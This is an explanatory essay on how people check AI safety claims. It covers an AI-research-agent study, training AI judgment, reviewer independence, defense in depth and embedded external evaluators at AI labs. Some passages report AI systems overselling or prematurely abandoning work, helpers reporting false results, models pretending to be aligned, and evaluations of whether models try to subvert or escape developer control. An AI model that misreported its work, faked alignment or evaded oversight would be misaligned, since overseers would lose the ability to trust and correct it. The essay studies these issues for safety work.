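In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can do research without a score to guide it. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers. One was about the structure of AI models' *personas*, the characters they adopt, and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data. An AI system running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of computing for its own reasoning, plus money for experiments, to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the results.

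The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The AI had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and its first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But it gave up on promising ideas after small, weak tests. In the persona project, it planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, it tried and rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such approach would work. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a general claim with a few examples.

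A safety assessment can easily contain the same mistake. An AI that checks a system for signs of scheming in six ways and finds none may conclude that none exist. In Nguyen's field, someone can refute this kind of conclusion by finding an approach that works. With a deployed AI system, people might instead discover the mistake when the system causes harm.

Some of the results are reassuring. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the AI had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. It dropped its more impressive claims when the evidence went against them. AI helpers reported false results to the main AI five times, and it caught them all. The reviewers also easily saw that the papers were bad. Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that look convincing, and the errors in these papers didn't convince the reviewers. But the reviewers had spent months on the same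 questions, and few people reviewing an AI's safety research will have already done the research themselves.

AI reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses as the humans. The AI's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The AI responded by adding qualifications and narrowing its claims when it should have rethought the project. It also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether AI reviewers judge research well. The reviewers rejected two bad papers, but they might have rejected good ones too.

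Opus 4.8 seems to have oversold its work less than the models Greenblatt described. When it reported that it had finished, it disclosed that its own review still rated the work a "weak reject". But it also stopped early, as those models had. Both projects left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one ended seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. Greenblatt had expected more progress on stopping early than on overselling. Two projects are too few to judge his forecasts, which run until April 2027, and Kirgis and colleagues had told the AI to double-check its helpers' work.

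Their study has other weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The AI also had to produce a paper, so it couldn't simply report that it had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders already doubted that AI would soon improve itself out of human control. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's software, and found most of the same problems. They plan to try more papers and newer models.

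None of this is necessarily permanent, since most of their colleagues underestimated the AI. Before the experiments, nine of the eleven who answered expected it to get stuck in errors that it couldn't resolve, but it resolved all but one by itself.

### How far success on scored tasks carries over

Carlsmith's case for beginning with testable research depends on distinguishing three kinds of research. In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research, people judge the work by a score, as in the Anthropic study. In ordinary empirical science, people also have to decide whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean, but further experiments can show whether they were right. In conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy and some arguments about how a superintelligence would behave, people can judge the work only by thinking and arguing.

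AI systems have done well at the first kind of alignment research. Kirgis and colleagues studied projects of the second kind, and the AI failed at them. Neither study tested the third kind. Carlsmith thinks a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to take over more and more of this work.

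In Carlsmith's plan, empirical research is meant to help people check conceptual work, so the plan doesn't require AI systems' skill at scored tasks to turn into good judgment by itself. AI systems could, for example, run many experiments on ways of helping people judge arguments, or study a model's inner workings to learn when to trust it. He argues that people have a good record of judging empirical science, and that companies that want AI to design products or cure diseases will also need better ways to check its work.

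He also sees limits to this, because companies may solve the problem for medicine too late to help with alignment, and a mistake in product design is much less dangerous than one in alignment. Better checks may not be enough. He doubts that a large team of average online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if they divided up the work and listened to AI systems debate it. Human experts might be in the same position with research by a superhuman AI. But his plan starts with AI systems that only match the best human researchers, and he is cautiously optimistic that developers can build those without relying on big conceptual advances that nobody can test.

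This plan needs AI systems that are as good as top experts at empirical research, so the results from Kirgis and colleagues are a problem for it in the short run, but they don't show that it will fail. An AI that can't yet choose good experiments could still run experiments that people choose. Letting the AI choose experiments would be more dangerous once its papers could get past expert reviewers without being right.

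Another approach is to train AI systems directly in good judgment. The essay *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to*, by a writer who posts as joshc, responds to the worry that an AI will only repeat its trainers' bad ideas. Joshc thinks people can recognize good reasoning without knowing the answer. For example, they could ask an AI how student loan policies will affect university enrollment, and reward it for responding well to evidence and pointing out what it doesn't know. A question about gun control would work less well, because graders might reward answers they already agreed with. Developers could train several such advisers under slightly different conditions and have them debate whether to deploy a new model.

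Joshc compares the graders to curling players, who can nudge a stone toward the target by sweeping the ice in front of it but can't place it there. The approach also depends on AI systems that honestly try to do the job and keep doing so as the research gets harder. Joshc admits that an AI might instead learn to tell people what they want to hear, and expects that developers will need more research to rule this out.

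One reader objected that joshc had misunderstood the worry about slop, which the reader took to mean work that is "very subtly bad" and hard to tell from good work. The reader's example was AI-written mathematics that takes longer to correct than to do from scratch. Joshc replied that an AI trained this way would also look for subtle mistakes, to the extent that human graders could identify them. But the dangerous mistakes are the ones graders can't identify, and to avoid those, the AI would have to become better at finding mistakes than the people who trained it.

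That could happen, but Bowkis and colleagues explain why it would be hard to confirm. Suppose developers want an AI to design a good test of honesty, and train it to predict the results of existing tests. It may learn a lot about what makes models honest, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, it may only learn to predict a bad measure. Developers can't easily find out which has happened, because they would need to know whether the AI's new test was good.

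Tests based on completed research partly avoid this problem. Joshc suggests training an AI on no data from after 2020, then checking whether it can make discoveries that people have made since. Bowkis and colleagues also recommend testing AIs on finished projects too recent for them to have learned about. To do well, an AI would have to choose what to investigate and decide what the results meant, which takes much more than skill at raising a score.

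These tests still depend on what experts currently believe. If physicists had set such a test in 1880, they would have marked an AI wrong for doubting the ether. A more informative test would measure whether an AI could anticipate discoveries that proved most experts wrong, but alignment is a young field with few such discoveries.

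## Choosing safeguards against bad motives and against bad judgment

Testing an AI system on discoveries it hasn't seen checks its judgment. It doesn't stop a company from hiding a bad result. A law against hiding results would address that, but it wouldn't make the test better at predicting how a superintelligence will behave. Most safeguards act mainly on motives or mainly on judgment, so anyone choosing among them needs to know which is the bigger problem.

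### Disclosure, liability and whistleblowers

*Disclosure of interests* tells an outsider what someone stands to gain. If a researcher who calls a system safe owns shares in the company that will sell it, an outsider who knows this can give the verdict less weight, but it's hard to know how much less. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins that they saw briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who had studied it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, the average value they suggested rose from about $20 to about $24. The people guessing discounted the advice, but by too little to cancel the rise, so disclosure made their guesses worse.

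*Liability* makes a company pay for harm to other people, which shared fate gives a selfish engineer no reason to count. The precaution that was worth only $1,000 to that engineer would save 800,000 lives on average, worth $8 trillion at Jones's figure of $10 million per life. A company that had to pay for all those lives would take the precaution. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could pay $8 trillion, and after an extinction there would be no court to order the payment.

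People can therefore sue only over smaller disasters. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The suit gives OpenAI a reason to prevent more break-ins, but preventing them would help prevent extinction only if the two share causes. The suit may also lead employees to avoid putting their worries in writing, because a court could find them.

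*Whistleblower protection* helps employees report what their managers would rather hide. The night before the shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them. Allan McDonald, who ran the booster project and had refused to approve the launch, told investigators about the argument. The company demoted him and relented only after members of Congress objected. OceanGate fired the director who had criticized Titan's hull. Employees who don't fear retaliation will speak up sooner, but they can report only problems that somebody inside has noticed, so protecting them doesn't help when everyone at a company wrongly believes that its tests are good enough.

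### What lawsuits did for anesthesia

Liability can also improve judgment if it pushes people to find better methods. The law professors David Hyman and Charles Silver say this happened in American anesthesia in a 2005 article on malpractice. In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists were paying high insurance premiums, and a television program had alarmed the public about their mistakes. Their professional society responded by studying insurers' files on past lawsuits to learn what kept going wrong. About a third of the injuries involved breathing. For example, a doctor might mistakenly put a breathing tube into the esophagus, an error that a monitor can reveal in time to fix.

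Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted monitoring standards in 1985, and the society adopted national ones in 1986. According to the Institute of Medicine's 1999 report on medical errors, anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 5,000 operations in the early 1980s to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 300,000.

The standards may explain only part of this. At the Harvard hospitals, healthy patients had 10 serious anesthesia accidents in 757,000 operations before the standards and one in 244,000 afterwards, when the old rate would have produced about three. Even if the standards made no difference, there would be about a 21% chance that at most one of the 11 accidents fell in the second period.

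A large Danish trial, published in 1993, randomly assigned 20,802 patients to surgery with or without a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Staff who had the clip noticed low oxygen about 19 times as often, but the two groups had similar rates of death and serious complications. Even this trial was too small to show whether oximeters prevent deaths from anesthesia, because at a rate of 1 death per 5,000 patients, it would include only about four such deaths.

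The fall may also be smaller than it looks. Robert Lagasse, an anesthesiologist, argued in 2002 that studies had counted anesthesia deaths in different ways, and he found a rate of about 1 in 13,000 in his own hospitals. Drugs, equipment and training improved over the same years too, so nobody can say how many lives the monitors saved.

But it's fairly clear how liability helped. It gave doctors a reason to change, and they learned what to change from the lawsuit files. AI companies may soon have plenty of files on break-ins to learn from in the same way, but they'll have no past extinctions to study.

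### Why a larger stake wouldn't help much

Suppose a company tried to strengthen shared fate by making researchers bet their savings on every safety verdict. If AI killed everyone, they would lose the savings anyway, so the bet adds no deterrent in the case that matters most. It might discourage lies about smaller disasters, but that would reduce only the false "safe" verdicts that come from bad motives.

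The bet doesn't lower e, the error rate of well-meaning researchers, unless they know a better way to check their work and aren't using it. Researchers who are already afraid of dying have probably used the methods they know, and much larger bonuses hardly helped the students in Nairobi. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, Yudkowsky and Soares mention Isaac Newton, who spent decades on fruitless alchemy and poisoned himself with mercury. Having his own health at stake couldn't give him a theory of chemistry.

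A stake can still persuade researchers to get a second opinion, which would lower e. An outsider should therefore pay more attention to the checks researchers have accepted than to how much they have to lose.

### Predictions, thresholds and track records

Recording predictions in advance keeps people from remembering their forecasts as better than they were. Before a test, each researcher writes down the probability of a particular result. A common way to score the forecast is to square the difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the result happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave a model a 90% chance of passing scores 0.81 if it fails, while a colleague who said 60% scores 0.36. Lower scores are better, so an overconfident researcher will have a worse average over many tests. The method fails when people predict only easy things, and nobody can build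 up a record on something that happens once.

A forecast about AI progress shows why this is useful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration either. If these figures measure the same thing, people who worry a great deal about AI still underestimated how fast it was advancing, and readers can see how far off Greenblatt was because he gave a number.

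Fixing a threshold before a test stops people from deciding afterwards that a bad result is good enough, as NASA did when it accepted the shuttle's eroded seals. But somebody still has to judge whether a system has crossed the threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the same report. Its best estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that Anthropic's models had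 plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A limit of 2 alone isn't enough to decide a case this close. If the estimate were 1.9 with a standard error of 0.3 (invented numbers), there would be about a 37% chance that the true figure was above 2. A company could promise in advance to act unless it was 95% sure that the true figure was below the limit. With the same standard error, any estimate above about 1.5 would then trigger action. This would leave less room for wishful thinking, though somebody would still have to estimate the error honestly.

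A record of past accuracy can show whose judgment to trust, but building one takes a long time when failures are rare. In his appendix to the official report on Challenger, Feynman pointed out that if the managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 were right, NASA would lose one about every three months at that rate of launches.

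Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger. Suppose an outsider had at first thought the two estimates equally likely to be right. The 24 successes would have raised the probability of the managers' estimate only to 56%, because a shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk per flight would also survive 24 flights 79% of the time. It would have taken the loss of the 25th flight, which killed seven people, to raise the probability of the engineers' estimate to about 99.9%.

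Feynman found better evidence in the history of other rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought special care might bring this down to 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle program ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights. Alignment researchers have no record of earlier superintelligences from which to estimate the risk.

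Neither the managers nor the engineers flew on the shuttle, so a difference in personal danger can't explain their disagreement about its risk. Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to reassure the government and keep its money, or that they may have sincerely believed their estimate because of "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. Whistleblower protection would have helped if the managers were misleading the government, but if they were sincere, they needed to compare their estimate with the engineers'.

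### What a second reviewer adds

Feynman had a higher opinion of the shuttle's software, partly because a separate group tested the code and treated the programmers as adversaries. Independent reviewers help most when they make different mistakes from the people whose work they check.

Suppose a well-meaning reviewer wrongly passes an unsafe system 30% of the time. If a second reviewer is equally reliable and makes independent mistakes, both will pass it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Adding the second reviewer helps far more than perfect motives did in the earlier example.

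Now suppose that half of each reviewer's errors come from a blind spot they share. In 15% of unsafe systems, the danger is one that neither can see. They must each miss about 18% of the other systems to reach 30% overall, and both will miss about 3% of those. Together, they pass an unsafe system about

15% + 0.85 × 3% ≈ 18%

of the time, twice as often as independent reviewers would.

| Number of reviewers | Unsafe systems that all pass, independent errors | Unsafe systems that all pass, half of errors from a shared blind spot |
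|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15% |

A less skilled reviewer with different blind spots can be more useful than a second expert of the same kind. If the first expert misses 30% of unsafe systems and the less skilled reviewer independently misses 40%, the pair will pass only 12%. The less skilled reviewer remains the better choice as long as they miss fewer than about 59%.

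More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each one wrongly rejects a safe system 10% of the time and a company needs them all to approve, two reviewers will block 19% of safe systems and five will block 41%. A company under pressure to release its models may then start overruling its reviewers.

### Whether alignment methods fail together

Alignment methods can also fail in the same conditions as one another. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines *defense in depth*, the use of several imperfect protections in the hope that they won't all fail at once. Ten independent protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one of every ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same conditions, they all fail at once 10% of the time, so ten protections are no safer than one.

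Dung and Mai took seven methods of making AI systems behave well and asked which of seven conditions might defeat each one. Three of the methods are cheap and fit the way companies already build models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Another method replaces the human raters with an AI that follows written principles. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All of these might fail if:

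- AI abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps,
- models learn early on to pretend that they are aligned,
- narrow training on something bad, such as writing insecure code, spreads to the rest of a model's behavior,
- judging an answer isn't much easier than producing it, or
- good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

Other combinations look better, such as *AI debate* with *representation engineering*. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, which may expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. In representation engineering, researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. This method may miss a model that learned early to pretend, but it doesn't depend on a human judge or on the debaters not conspiring. Dung and Mai want more research on combining the two. The combination might still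 fail if good behavior didn't carry over to new situations, a weakness Dung and Mai find in six of the seven methods.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it includes no measured failure rates. Two methods that share a weakness each have some real chance of failing in that condition, but they might not fail on the same occasions. Dung and Mai are also inconsistent about *iterated amplification*, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs. They list it in their table as safe from deception and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They leave out monitoring and safety tests, which are much of what outside evaluators do, so we can't use their results to estimate how often evaluators and developers would make the same mistake.

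### How likely a safety argument is to be wrong

In 1999, before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, people worried that it might create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. The physicists would have died too, which makes this an unusually pure case of shared fate. Their reviewers argued that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. One team used this to put the risk over ten years below about 1 in 50 million. The physicist Adrian Kent later pointed out that, with six billion people alive, even that risk amounted to 120 expected deaths.

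People had similar worries about black holes before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva in 2008. Physicists expected any tiny black hole to evaporate at once, but nobody had seen this happen, so reviewers also asked what would follow if the theory was wrong. Cosmic rays would then make lasting black holes too, but those might fly straight through the Earth, while some made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones and have survived. Each new argument covered a way the previous one might have failed.

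In 2010, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used the collider reviews to ask how likely such an argument is to contain a mistake. If C is a catastrophe and S means that the safety argument is sound, their formula is

P(C) = P(C | S) × P(S) + P(C | not S) × P(not S)

The first product is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the same calculation for a flawed argument. Suppose the stated risk is 1 in 50 million, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were flawed. The last two numbers are invented. The total risk is then about 1 in 8 million, six times the stated risk, and most of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

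The formula doesn't depend on whether the physicists would die too. A second argument would help much more if its chance of being flawed were independent of the first's. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million, and the total risk would fall back to roughly the stated 1 in 50 million.

The formula is easy to abuse, because anyone can make a risk look large by choosing a large number for P(C | not S), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in that argument isn't evidence of danger. There was little other reason to expect a disaster from colliders, but many experts think there is for superintelligence. If a safety case puts the risk at 1%, has a 20% chance of being flawed, and would leave a 30% risk if it were, the total risk is 6.8%. A company that reported only the 1% would badly mislead outsiders,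 even if it were completely honest.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

After Amodei offered outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic in September 2026, Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Until recently, evaluators often tested only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late testing couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI says it uses outside assessors partly to protect against "self-confirmation", which is a worry about judgment.

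Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the risk of chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

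METR had started its study of how fast Anthropic is advancing before this arrangement, using private data and interviews with staff. The study tested both motives and judgment, since METR could see whether Anthropic was hiding anything and form its own view of the data. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could show others how to go faster. He may well be right, but the public still has to trust METR's judgment on evidence that METR itself describes as open to several interpretations.

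OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to escape their developers' control.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception.
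- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims that Apollo Research will test: that training didn't encourage models to subvert control, that strong tests don't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes verifying or falsifying a developer's stated safety claims. Checking records can expose a lie about such a claim, and running new experiments can expose an honest mistake. But every claim could be true of an unsafe system if the list leaves out an important danger. METR will set its own priorities within the training run, which gives it a better chance of finding a danger that nobody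 thought to list.

The terms of access limit what outside assessors can find. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

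Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint about the whole program. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that nobody gets to read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. Those conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

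Employees must also feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, then whichever account of the firings is right, evaluators will have trouble finding honest mistakes too, because the people who know about the weak points will keep quiet.

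### The accord, the Illinois law and safety cases

The heads of the leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under this voluntary agreement, each company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by CNBC. OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of meeting this commitment. Each company picks its own auditor, so one could choose a firm that only checks paperwork while another invites its harshest critics.

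Illinois's audit law, SB 315, makes audits a legal duty instead of a promise, so it is harder for a company to back out when they become inconvenient. This mainly guards against bad motives. An audit that checks whether a company followed its own safety plan can catch a broken promise, but it can catch bad judgment only if the auditor is also free to say that the plan is inadequate.

OpenAI has also proposed requiring a safety case before training continues. This mainly guards against bad judgment, since other people can check a written argument for weak steps. It does little good if the people who wrote the argument also decide whether it is sound. Transluce will be able to read some of OpenAI's safety case documents during its six weeks.

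| Scheme | Standing in December 2026 | What it tests | Whether reviewers share the developers' assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluators | METR at work, other partnerships at an early stage | Both motives and judgment | Probably many of them |
| OpenAI's assessors | Short pilots with limited access | Both, within the agreed topics | Probably many of them |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Depends on the auditor's task | Depends on whom the company picks |
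| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Mainly motives, unless auditors can question the safety plan | Depends on the auditor |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Company proposal | Mainly judgment | Yes, if the developers approve their own case |

### What outsiders don't know and what they want

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. Other evaluators also have ties to AI companies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes several earlier projects with OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have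 a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations and already runs a business group with it, although Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the companies they evaluate.

These ties could affect motives, because evaluators may not want to embarrass friends or lose a client. They could also affect judgment even if every evaluator is fair, because people who read the same papers and talk every day are likely to overlook the same things. Paying evaluators from an independent fund would help with motives but not with judgment.

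Developers can reply that real outsiders know too little. Developers know their own models, have access to private results and may have spent years on questions that an evaluator has six weeks to learn. METR's staff had expected less acceleration at Anthropic before they saw the private data, which partly supports this reply. But it also supports giving outsiders better access, because seeing the data changed the staff's minds.

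Outsiders can also be biased toward alarm. An evaluator who finds a frightening flaw gets more attention than one who finds nothing, and Summerfield and colleagues saw signs of groupthink among people who study scheming. An evaluator who called every system unsafe would never pass a dangerous one, but the verdicts wouldn't help anyone tell dangerous systems from safe ones.

Evaluators should therefore follow the same rules as developers. They can record their predictions before they see the data, and count false alarms as well as missed dangers. A company could also choose two evaluators who expect opposite results and have them agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. The two might still share an assumption, but it is less likely to be the one they are arguing about.
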